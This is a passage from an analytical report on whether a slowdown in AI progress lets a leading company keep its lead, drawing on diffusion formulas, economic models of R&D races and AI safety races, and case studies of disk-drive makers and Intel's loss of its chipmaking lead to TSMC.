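Cutting δ is more effective. Both resting times have δ in the denominator, so halving diffusion doubles them. The AI Futures Project suggests that America could end up further ahead by slowing down while it improved its security, because its companies cannot yet stop other governments stealing their models. That could happen if the leader halved both its own speed and diffusion. The lag would then settle at about nine months and the catch-up time at nearly fourteen, both longer than before the slowdown. But halving diffusion would be hard, because better security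 does not stop rivals from reading published papers, hiring the leader's staff or, unless the leader also restricts access to its products, distilling them.

Economists have long applied similar rules to whole countries. In the second model of Nelson and Phelps, technology diffuses to the follower, which does no research of its own. The resting gap is wider when the frontier moves faster, and it closes completely if the frontier stands still. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) adds the follower's own innovation. Every country then ends up growing at the leader's rate, at a fixed fraction of the leader's level. Both models measure the gap as a percentage rather than in points, but for small gaps they imply nearly the same lag as the rule above.

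### How much depends on the starting lag

The six-month lag is the middle of a range, and the ends of the range give very different results. Gan works out that with a twelve-month catch-up time, diffusion must supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Applying the resting formulas to each case, for a leader that halves its speed alone, gives:

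| Lag before the slowdown | Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's old speed | δ | Lag after the slowdown | Catch-up time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6% | 0.24 | 3.7 months | 9.1 months |
| 6 months | 20% | 0.13 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| 8 months | 42% | 0.07 | 2.3 months | 2.5 months |

The leader with the longest lead fares worst in a slowdown. If its follower is eight months behind and would need only twelve months to catch up without the leader's help, the follower must be doing much of the work itself, so it barely slows when the leader does. The leader that was only four months ahead keeps most of its lead because its follower depends mainly on the leader's progress.

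A longer calendar lag does not always help a leader that plans to slow down. The leader also needs to know how much the follower's progress depends on the leader, which it can't work out from the lag alone.

### A ceiling

If the ceiling is 106 points and the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research, then without any slowdown the leader reaches the ceiling after six months and the follower after twelve. From month six to month twelve, the gap shrinks by 1 point a month. The calendar lag stays at six months until the follower reaches the ceiling, when the lead disappears.

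At full speed, the leader in this example would reach the goal in six months and the follower in a year. If the whole field slows to half speed, the leader arrives after a year and the follower after two, so the lead lasts twice as long. If only the leader slows to half speed, the lead still ends after a year, when both arrive together.

A leader that reaches a ceiling has stopped advancing, so Gan's formula for catch-up time applies. If the follower depended mostly on diffusion, as in the twelve-month example, it would catch up a year after the leader reached the ceiling. It would also catch up eventually under any other rule that keeps it advancing.

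Real ceilings are rarely so abrupt. When scores level off gradually, as they did on MMLU, the lead ends once the difference in scores is too small to matter, which may happen while the follower is still a year behind.

### The results side by side

Before speeds halved, the gap in each case below was 6 points and the lag was six months. The catch-up time was also six months, except for the follower with diffusion, where it was twelve.

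| How the follower advances | Slowdown | Performance gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies after six months | Field-wide | Falls to 3 points | Stays at 6 months | Stays at 6 months |
| Copies after six months | Leader-only | Falls to 3 points | Stays at 6 months | Stays at 6 months |
| Own research | Field-wide | Stays at 6 points | Rises to 12 months | Rises to 12 months |
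| Own research | Leader-only | Gone after a year | Gone after a year | Gone after a year |
| Own research and diffusion | Field-wide | Falls to 3 points | Rises to 8 months, then returns to 6 | Jumps to 16 months, then returns to 12 |
| Own research and diffusion | Leader-only | Falls to 2.2 points | Rises to 7 months, then falls to 4.5 | Falls to 6.8 months |
| Own research, ceiling at 106 | Field-wide | Gone after two years | Gone after two years | Gone after two years |
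| Own research, ceiling at 106 | Leader-only | Gone after a year | Gone after a year | Gone after a year |

Unless progress hits a ceiling, a field-wide slowdown never reduces either measure of time below its starting value. A slowdown that affects only the leader shortens the catch-up time under every rule except pure copying. The performance gap is a poor guide to either measure, because when it falls to 3 points, the catch-up time can be six months or twelve.

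### Weak points

The twelve-month catch-up time is a judgment for which the AI Futures Project gives no calculation, and Gan calls it an illustrative input. Gan derives δ from it, so the finding that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress is a consequence of that assumption and can't be evidence for it. Gan's fuller model, in which research speeds up over time, gives almost the same share (81%, with a δ of 0.106), but it also assumes the twelve-month catch-up time.

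An independent estimate looks similar. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. Trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave just under nine months. But the same analyst estimated that the calendar lag at the time was only about five months.

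But this forecast assumes that American companies keep releasing models, which Chinese developers can learn from, so it doesn't give a catch-up time. If diffusion matters as much as Gan's numbers imply, Chinese developers would have needed longer than scaling01 estimates had American companies stopped in April. The forecast is therefore consistent with a catch-up time of a year or more, but it is weak evidence because it extends a straight line eight months into the future.

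Nobody has measured δ directly. *America First* lists the share of a foreign model's progress that comes from American models as a figure worth having. The evidence so far only rules out the extremes. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own, so a is not zero. But distillation is only one kind of diffusion, and the argument doesn't show how much Chinese companies gain from American papers, staff or ideas.

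Diffusion also probably comes in bursts. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes Chinese developers locking in gains each time they distill a new generation of American models. Rivals can't distill a model they can't use, so a leader that kept improving its models in private but released fewer of them might lose less of its lead than the formulas suggest.

The most serious doubt is whether δ stays the same when the whole field slows. If copying became harder along with everything else, a, ν and δ would all halve, and the race would run at half speed. The gap would stay at 6 points, but the lag would double to twelve months and the catch-up time to twenty-four, instead of both returning to their old values.

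Which is more likely depends on why the field has slowed. If new ideas have become harder to find, δ might hardly change, because papers and people move as fast as before. It might even rise, since a slower field gives followers time to absorb what the leader knows. If compute has become scarce, copying should slow too, because a follower needs chips to train on a rival's outputs. A field-wide slowdown that leaves the lead in time unchanged is therefore a middle case.

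δ may also depend on the size of the gap. Benhabib and Spiegel compare the usual rule with one in which diffusion weakens when the follower is very far behind, perhaps because it can't yet use what the leader has. A follower can then lose touch for good. Their data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favour this second rule. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per person in 1960 to gain ground on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

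Under this rule, a follower avoids falling ever further behind only if its capacity to absorb technology exceeds the difference between the leader's rate of innovation and the follower's. A field-wide slowdown shrinks that difference, so it could let a follower that had been falling away recover, while faster progress could cause one that was barely keeping up to fall away. Chinese AI companies are probably far from falling away. They are months behind, and Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, according to Brookings.

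Finally, all these rules fix the follower's speed in advance. In Gan's fuller model, the follower's compute keeps growing while the leader is paused, so the follower catches up faster the later it starts. A follower that sees the leader slow down may also decide to spend more on research, or that it can afford to spend less.

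## How leaders and followers change their effort as the gap changes

How much a follower spends on research can determine whether a lead lasts. The follower that would need twelve months to catch up does its own research at a fifth of the leader's old speed. If the leader halved its speed and the follower sped up its own research to match, the gap would shrink towards zero. If the follower instead stopped its research and only copied, the leader would stay ahead at any speed above zero.

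### When the follower gives up

In the 1980s the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled races in which two firms work through a series of steps towards a prize, such as a patent. Each firm sees the other's progress and can change its spending. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a follower several steps behind has one chance in ten of winning. The expected value of carrying on is 10, so the follower drops out if the remaining research would cost 15. With nobody close behind, the leader can finish without hurrying. Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, notes that in races with a finish line the firm in front usually pulls further ahead.

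If progress becomes harder for everyone, so that each step costs twice as much, the follower's chance of winning is no better, but its remaining research now costs 30. Some followers that would have continued now give up. On this reasoning, a field-wide slowdown protects the leader. The effect is weaker if the winner of a slower race also keeps its prize for longer, because a more valuable prize can justify continuing despite a low chance of winning.

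AI, like most industries, has no agreed finish line. *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019) models industries where innovation never ends. In the model, a follower one step behind can innovate as cheaply as the leader, and if it succeeds, it takes the lead. A follower two steps behind faces such high costs that it stops trying. A leader one step ahead therefore has a strong reason to get two steps ahead, and once it does, both firms stop innovating. They start again only when the leader's advantage wears off, for example because a patent expires or its knowledge spreads.

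Piazza and Zheng give the steam engine as an example. James Watt patented the separate condenser in 1769, and several engineers then designed better engines. Their designs needed Watt's condenser, so none reached the market until the patent expired.

In this model, a large lead causes slow progress. The length of the lead depends on how quickly the advantage wears off. If the advantage has a 10% chance of wearing off each year, the lead lasts ten years on average, whatever the pace of innovation was before. Piazza and Zheng also find that among the leading firms in ten research-intensive American industries since 1962, research spending first rises and then falls as a firm's advantage grows. Spending starts to fall once a firm has more than half the market or has led for about ten years. These findings fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that old, dominant firms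 run out of good projects.

Under Gan's rule, by contrast, a follower speeds up as it falls behind. AI has looked more like that so far, because Chinese developers kept competing after they fell six or seven months behind.

### Why a leader may hold back

In 1983, the economist Jennifer Reinganum argued that a leader puts less effort into inventing a product that would replace its own than a challenger does, if nobody knows when the research will succeed. Suppose the leader earns 10 a year from its product, and a new product that would make the old one worthless would earn 15. The leader would gain 5 a year by inventing the new product, while a challenger would gain 15. Extra effort by the leader brings forward the day when it gives up its existing 10, so it has less reason to try hard.

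But a leader also wants to stop a challenger from innovating first. In the example, this motive is equally strong for both firms, because each gets 15 if it wins and nothing if it loses. Suppose instead that the innovation is a small improvement, and that a challenger who made it would have to share the market. The leader would earn 11 if it made the improvement itself and 5 if the challenger did, while the challenger would earn 4 or nothing. The leader has 6 at stake and the challenger only 4, so the leader has good reason to innovate first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument for pre-emption in 1982.

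How a slowdown affects the leader's effort depends on why progress slows. If each improvement is smaller, the leader has more reason than its challengers to keep spending. If breakthroughs become rarer but stay just as disruptive, the challengers have more reason to keep spending than the leader does.

Philippe Aghion and his co-authors added a reason for level rivals to work hardest. Firms that sell the same product at the same cost undercut each other until neither makes a profit, and they can escape this by innovating. In Steinmetz's model, a firm level with its rival earns nothing, while firms one, two and three steps ahead earn 63%, 86% and 95% of the most they could ever earn. The first step ahead is therefore worth far more than any later one. A slowdown that brings rivals level should make them spend more on research, which would partly reverse the slowdown. If it leaves one firm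 far ahead, that firm has little reason to hurry.

The follower's effort depends on how it catches up. When Steinmetz requires the follower to repeat the leader's steps one at a time, the follower tries less hard as it falls further behind, and the leader tries harder as it gets further ahead. Even so, the leader always spends less than the follower, so the two keep overtaking each other.

If past research makes future success more likely, however, the leader's effort falls as its lead grows, because it can rely on the knowledge it has accumulated. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, had already found that under some conditions the firm that is behind works harder to catch up. Earlier models missed this because success in them depended only on current spending, so a firm with ten years of research was no closer to a discovery than a newcomer. In Steinmetz's version,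 knowledge also fades as experienced staff leave, so a leader that eases off during a slow period may look safe for some time while its advantage shrinks.

In the model in Jo and Kim's *Heterogeneous Innovations and Growth under Imperfect Technology Spillovers* (2025), firms with a technological advantage put more effort into improving their own products when rivals are slow to learn, because they can keep what they gain. By that logic, an AI company that stopped rivals from distilling its models would have more reason to speed up, even if it had added the security so that it could slow down.

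### When experience stops counting

A leader can also lose its lead by being too good at the old technology. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses this idea to explain why the Netherlands lost its economic leadership to Britain and Britain then lost it to America.

In one model, workers become more productive with experience, but each year of experience adds less than the one before. The leading country has the most experience and pays the highest wages. Suppose its workers make 10 units a day with the old technology and earn a daily wage of 2, while workers in the lagging country earn 1. A new technology then appears with which beginners make only 6 units a day, though it will eventually be more productive than the old one. The leader's labor cost is 0.20 a unit with the old technology and would be 0.33 with the new one, so it keeps the old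 one. The follower can use the new technology at a cost of 0.17 a unit, which undercuts the leader. The follower's workers then become more productive quickly, while the leader's productivity has nearly stopped rising, and eventually the follower overtakes the leader.

The Dutch, rich from shipping, banking and trade, showed little interest in cotton spinning in the eighteenth century, and the poorer English took it up. British income per head was 27% above American income in 1870 and 35% below it in 1950, according to Angus Maddison's figures, quoted by Brezis and colleagues.

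Gradual progress alone never displaces the leader in this case, even when that progress slows, because the follower can't gain experience in an industry where it has no foothold. But the slower the old technology improves, the easier it is for a country with a new technology to overtake the leader.

This argument depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI. Brezis and colleagues assume that experience benefits a country's whole industry rather than the particular firm that gains it, so no firm will accept losses now to improve later. A firm that keeps most of what it learns could switch to a new technology early. The closest AI has come to such a switch was the move to reasoning models in 2024, which OpenAI began while it was the leader. The new method also built on the old one instead of making it worthless.

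### What disk-drive makers did

Hard disk drives, which store data on spinning disks, are a good test of these theories because the technology moved fast and a trade publication recorded almost every manufacturer every year.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory implies. Lerner also accounted for differences in technological opportunity, shortages of money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own computers or where there were many newcomers, which makes sense if rivalry with the leader mattered less in those cases.

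*Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, which covers disk drive makers worldwide from 1965 to 1998, found that the firm that fit the most data on a given area of disk in one year was less likely to innovate in the next than the firms just behind it. Firms far behind also survived longer than one would expect if laggards gave up.

Hard disk drives shrank over several generations, from 14 inches across to 2.5. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) uses 1,378 yearly records of 178 firms to study why established makers were slow to change. Only about half of these makers ever moved to a new generation, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

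To separate the causes, Igami estimated how far buyers treated old and new drives as substitutes, how much each type of firm made from them, and what it cost to start making the new ones. Igami then simulated how the industry would have developed if firms had ignored one motive at a time. Established firms could switch more cheaply than newcomers could enter and had strong reasons to pre-empt them, but they still waited. At least 51% of the delay came from reluctance to take sales from their own older drives. Much of what looks like bureaucratic slowness may therefore be a sensible effort to protect profits.

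Leaders did better within a generation than between generations. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models small firms that sell their own products when they pioneer a new generation or improve a young one, but license their inventions to others once a generation matures. In the model, leadership of mature generations persists, and tests on drive makers from 1977 to 1997 support the model. This fits Brezis and colleagues' account of countries, in which leaders keep their position while a technology matures and lose it when another replaces it.

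Firms can also mistake their own slowdown for an industry-wide one. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, a study of disk drive components, Clayton Christensen found that progress levelled off at particular firms but not across the industry. A firm that expected a technology to mature may have stopped working on it, making the forecast true for that firm alone. A leader that made this mistake would slow down while its followers did not.

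Evidence from outside the industry is less favourable to followers. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) used a method designed to isolate the effect of winning, and found that firms that won a race to patent an idea went on to do more related research than the losers. But firms racing to patent the same idea are close together, so the result is a poor guide to how a firm behaves when it is years ahead.

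The disk drive industry may also make followers look stronger than they would be in frontier AI. According to Igami, drive makers broadly shared a view of which products would come next, so a follower knew what to build and only had to build it. Followers in AI know roughly what the next model should be able to do, but often not how to train it. The disk drive industry also had far more competitors than frontier AI does, and entering frontier AI takes enormous amounts of compute.

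### Keeping customers and keeping a technical lead

Research on first movers seems to contradict the idea that slow progress lets followers catch up. Suarez and Lanzolla compare markets by how fast the technology improves and how fast demand grows. A first mover's lead is most likely to last when both are slow, as they were for Hoover in vacuum cleaners. It can also last when demand grows quickly but the technology improves slowly, as with sewing machines, if the firm can keep up with demand. When the technology improves quickly but demand grows slowly, as with early digital cameras, the first firm may pay for years of improvement before it sells much. When both are fast, as with personal computers, the first firm may do well for a while but seldom stays ahead.

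Leads have also shortened over the long run, but faster progress may not be the reason. *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, by Poletti, Engelland and Ling, cites Agarwal and Gort's study of 46 new products. It found that the first firm in a market had it to itself for an average of almost 33 years at the end of the nineteenth century, but only 3.4 years by the early 1980s. Poletti and colleagues find a further decline up to 2004. Products also improved faster over that century, so faster progress could explain the shorter leads. However, Agarwal and Gort attributed the change mainly to knowledge and skills passing more easily between firms. This diffusion would shorten leads even if technology moved no faster. The sample is also small and includes only products that looked important in hindsight.

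Separating market position from technical lead resolves much of the contradiction. When a product hardly changes, rivals have time to match it, but satisfied customers gain nothing by switching. The first firm can therefore lose its whole technical lead and keep its market. VisiCalc, the first user-friendly spreadsheet, came out in 1979, and two rivals followed within 30 months. Poletti and colleagues describe both rivals as superior products, but VisiCalc still led the market, and neither rival broke its hold on the computer makers that sold it with their machines.

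Only the technical lead matters for a company that wants time for safety work, because a rival with an equally capable model and few customers is just as able to cause a disaster. Revenue from customers pays for research that helps a company stay ahead, but it doesn't slow the company's rivals.

### Races in which going fast is dangerous

In the models so far, the worst outcome for a firm is losing the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, adds the risk that a team that rushes will build an AI that causes a disaster for everyone. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down.

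In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, let s be the chance, from 0 to 1, that the leader's AI is safe. A team's speed is its capability minus its level of safety, and the faster team wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both teams. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much each team minds the other winning.

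If the leader's capability is higher by Δ (delta), the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which is true as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The highest safety level the leader can choose is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1. At that level, if the teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and the lead is 0.3, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. If they mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance is 60%. If their capabilities are equal, the chance is zero, however mild the rivalry.

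In this model, a leader's caution depends on the performance gap, not on its lead in time. With diffusion, a field-wide slowdown could halve the gap while leaving the lead in time unchanged. A leader that was not already far enough ahead to choose complete safety would then have to halve its caution. This result is extreme partly because each team chooses once and cannot respond to the other's choice.

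Armstrong and his co-authors also found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is probably because, under the formula, two teams that discover they are level abandon all caution, although a leader that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study the same problem for countries that differ in capability and are unsure how far ahead or behind their rivals are.

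Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, playing in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a large prize. The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the greater the risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

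The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People took no fewer risks when the maximum danger was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. The fullest version of that analysis implies the following changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it).

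| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had just played safe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again than players who were behind. But choosing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from a player's taste for speed. The experiment is weak evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks.

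There is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness. When a player had chosen Safe and the rival Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 83% higher than if both had chosen Safe, for players in an average position. The effect of the rival's last move stayed positive in every version of the main analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this is an association, not proof of cause.

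Rivals can also copy each other's restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), a response to the proposals for pacing the frontier, analyzes when that could happen. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between zero and a maximum, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the highest level of capability people know how to handle, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. While the leader's capability is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment.

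The firms may both race flat out for ever, or they may pace themselves. Under pacing, the follower races until it draws level. The leader races to the threshold or a chosen distance above it, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader gives up its whole lead in return for a safer race. If safety starts too far behind, however, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

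Whether racing or pacing can last depends on the danger. Suppose that each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the logarithm of its profit, each unit of its rival's subtracts 1, and safety rises at half the firms' top speed of 1. Two firms that race together each gain an extra half unit of capability per period, which adds 0.5 to the growth of their profits. If the chance of disaster per period is below 0.5, racing is worth the risk to both, and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down alone loses more profit growth, 2 times a half, or 1, because its rival keeps racing. Racing therefore remains stable up to a danger of 1. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome can last, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

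Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range. A leader that paces against a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Racing is therefore the better choice, though only by about 1.5%. If the leader expected the rival to slow down after drawing level, it would do better to pace.

A field-wide slowdown makes restraint easier in this model if safety work does not slow as well. If the firms' top speed fell by a quarter and safety kept rising at the same rate, the two cut-offs would drop from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5 (assuming the danger is the same at any distance above the threshold). A danger of 0.9, which could previously have led to either endless racing or restraint, would then rule out endless racing.

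Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose rivals see a firm's progress only when it releases a model, six months after building it. A firm that secretly raced while its rival paced would gain three months' worth of full-speed progress before the rival could respond. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators such as METR report on their internal models.

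The model assumes that firms care only about profit. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to slow down. The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever firms do, so a leader that pauses gains nothing by assigning its researchers to safety work. That work is the main reason people have proposed using a lead to slow down.

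## Semiconductor leads before and after chip progress slowed

Chipmaking is a good test of these calculations because firms announce when they start making each new kind of chip, and outside laboratories cut the chips open to check. Progress also slowed in the 2010s, first at the leading company and later across the field.

### How fast the generations came

A chip is a piece of silicon covered with tiny switches called transistors, and chipmakers improve it mainly by making the transistors smaller. Each step, called a *process generation* or *node*, has its own manufacturing process and design rules. According to WikiChip's *Technology Node*, a full step shrinks the main dimensions to about 0.7 of their old size. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly a half, about twice as many transistors fit in the same area. *Moore's law*, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that this doubling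 happens about every two years.

Chipmakers name generations in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a newer generation. The number once matched a real length inside the transistor, but it is now closer to a brand name. Both WikiChip and the Hoover Institution treat Intel's 10-nanometre chips as roughly equal to the 7-nanometre chips of its rivals, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. Comparing chips by name would therefore make Intel look a generation further behind than it was. Scotten Jones's *Standard Node Trend* (2017) avoids this by converting every company's process to a common scale.

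On WikiChip's timeline, a new generation arrived every three years from 1984 to 1999 and roughly every two years from then until 2022. The next, 2 nanometres, took three years. By that measure, the field barely slowed before the 2020s, but the generation names overstate the pace. The transistor's gate, the part that turns it on and off, stopped getting shorter around 2007. Communications of the ACM reported an industry view that the cost of each transistor stopped falling somewhere between the 22- and 14-nanometre generations, which date from 2012 and 2014. More and more customers were deciding they did not need the newest process at that price.

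Chipmakers kept up the earlier pace only by doing far more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treated transistor numbers as growing a steady 35% a year since 1971, or doubling every two years. They estimated how many researchers the industry could hire by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing it by the pay of highly educated workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate had not changed, each researcher was contributing an eighteenth as much to it.

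The increase depends on whose spending is counted, ranging from a factor of 8 on the narrowest measure to 26 on the broadest. Intel's spending alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. On the main estimate, a company had to double its research about every ten years to keep progressing at the same rate, and with a constant research staff its rate would have halved in that time. Until 2014, the growing difficulty was therefore mainly a problem for firms that could not afford more research.

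### Intel slows down alone

Intel long held a lead of about three years in making processors. In 2007 it introduced high-k metal gates, which reduce the current that leaks from a transistor, and its rivals followed around 2010. In 2011 it introduced FinFETs, transistors built on a raised fin so that the gate can control the current from three sides. Its rivals began to follow in 2014. *Who Needs to Lead at the 14, 10 and 7nm nodes* (Jones, 2015) dates the end of this lead to the next step.

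Intel had been introducing a generation every two years, so its 14-nanometre process was due in 2013. It arrived in 2014, and Samsung's followed slightly later that year. TSMC introduced its equivalent at about the same time and increased production in 2015. Intel's version was denser because its rivals had shrunk the transistors but kept the previous generation's wiring. However, Intel usually brought out its process for phone-type chips about a year after the one for PC processors, and its rivals were already making phone-type chips.

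Intel's 10-nanometre process was due in 2015. In July of that year, Jones expected Intel, Samsung and TSMC to be level at 10 nanometres by early 2017. Intel did not make such chips in volume until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation. By then TSMC had been making its comparable 7-nanometre chips for a year.

| Technology | Intel | First rivals | Intel's lead |
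|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates | 2007 | About 2010 | 3 years |
| FinFETs | 2011 | 2014 | 3 years |
| 14 nanometres (TSMC's 16) | 2014 | Late 2014 | Less than a year |
| Intel's 10 nanometres, TSMC's 7 | 2019 | 2018 | 1 year behind |
| Intel 4 (first named 7 nanometres), TSMC's 5 | Late 2023 | 2020 | More than 3 years behind |
| Intel's 18A, TSMC's 2 nanometres | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | About level by date |

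In this case only the leader slowed down, and the rule for a follower that relies on its own research predicts the timing well. In 2011 Intel was three years ahead, or one and a half generations at the old pace. It then took eight years to advance two generations, while its rivals advanced about one every two years. They gained a quarter of a generation on Intel each year, so they should have caught up after six years, in 2017. TSMC was ahead by 2018, which would have been impossible for a follower that only copied Intel.

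"Own research" has to include the equipment suppliers' research here, though. Chipmakers buy their machines from the same few suppliers, and Intel's trouble did not interrupt those suppliers' research, so TSMC could keep advancing without learning anything from Intel.

Intel's market position outlasted its technical lead. Jones noted in 2015 that Intel had a near monopoly in PC processors and that the delay to its 14-nanometre process had not hurt its strong profit margins. The damage had appeared by April 2024, when, according to American Affairs, Intel ranked last of the three companies still mass-producing advanced processors and made none of the newest, 3-nanometre chips.

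Intel has since regained much of the lost ground. It started making 18A chips in late 2025, about when TSMC started making 2-nanometre chips, although TSMC's process fits more transistors into the same area. By July 2026, TechSpot reported, Intel was producing about 30,000 18A wafers a month, mainly for its own products. (A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many chips.) Intel also admitted that the process still suffered from variability, according to Tom's Hardware. In November 2026 its chief executive announced a first outside customer for 18A (Stan 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*), although the Japanese chip designer Socionext had said in August that it would use an improved version of the process.

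The next comparison is due in 2028, when Intel plans to start mass production of its next generation, 14A (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*), and TSMC plans to introduce its own, A14. Intel expects 14A's performance to be within 5% of A14's (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*). TSMC has promised that A14 chips will be up to 15% faster than its 2-nanometre chips at the same power, after about three years' work. At that slow pace, a 5% gap is worth about a year.

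Samsung has started producing new generations of chips at about the same time as TSMC without threatening its lead. Start dates don't show how many of the chips work. Samsung announced 3-nanometre production in mid-2022, some months before TSMC, but American Affairs describes credible reports that Samsung was faltering.

### Whether a close rival sped Intel up

The years before Intel's trouble give some evidence on how a follower affects the leader's pace. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the PC processor market, where Intel and its smaller rival AMD had 95% of sales. They used quarterly data on prices, costs, market shares and processor speeds from 1993 to 2004, when performance doubled about every seven quarters.

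In Goettler and Gordon's model, each firm spends money on research to improve its chips, and a firm that is behind improves more easily because it learns from the leader. Buyers already own a computer, so they upgrade only if new chips are sufficiently better than their old one. Goettler and Gordon chose the parameter values that best reproduced the data, then removed AMD and ran the model again.

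Without AMD, the best available chip would have improved 4.2% faster, by an average of 0.624 steps a quarter instead of 0.599. A monopolist still competes with the chips it has already sold, and it can charge about 50% more for new ones, which makes improving them more profitable. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because the higher prices would have outweighed the faster progress.

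The spread of ideas between firms had a larger effect. Goettler and Gordon modelled two equally capable firms. When the firms learned from each other, they were usually level or one step apart and took turns in the lead. When neither could learn from the other, the trailing firm gave up once it was seven steps behind. The leader then made less effort, and the frontier moved 0.438 steps a quarter, compared with 0.501 with learning. In this model, a leader that stops its ideas from spreading keeps its lead longer, but the frontier moves more slowly.

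Goettler and Gordon's result for a monopoly depends on most buyers already owning a computer. With enough first-time buyers, a monopolist would innovate more slowly than the two rivals. Their data end a decade before Intel's delays, which their model would not have predicted. AMD had sold its factories by then, and their estimates imply that a leader with a near monopoly should have innovated slightly faster. A lack of money probably did not hold Intel back. TSMC overtook Intel, and its growth came largely from phone chips, which were outside the market that Goettler and Gordon studied.

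### Fewer firms at the front

While TSMC was catching up with Intel, most other chipmakers stopped moving to new generations of chips. WikiChip counts the companies with a factory able to make processors and similar chips of each new generation.

| Generation | Year | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nanometres | 1999 | 27 |
| 130 nanometres | 2001 | 19 |
| 90 nanometres | 2003 | 14 |
| 65 nanometres | 2005 | 14 |
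| 45 nanometres | 2007 | 10 |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | 3 |

The cost of keeping up explains most of this. Advanced factories now cost $10 billion to $20 billion, according to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, and one of the newest machines for printing circuit patterns costs more than $400 million. A manufacturer that falls one generation behind can lose its customers for years. GlobalFoundries, which took over AMD's factories, stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018.

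The firms that stopped advancing also earned less per wafer. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* compares contract manufacturers, which make chips that other companies design. Between 2014 and 2019, TSMC's revenue per wafer rose by 13%. It fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at Taiwan's UMC and 19% at China's SMIC, none of which had gone beyond 12 or 14 nanometres. This widened TSMC's advantage over its smaller rivals in funding the next generation of chips.

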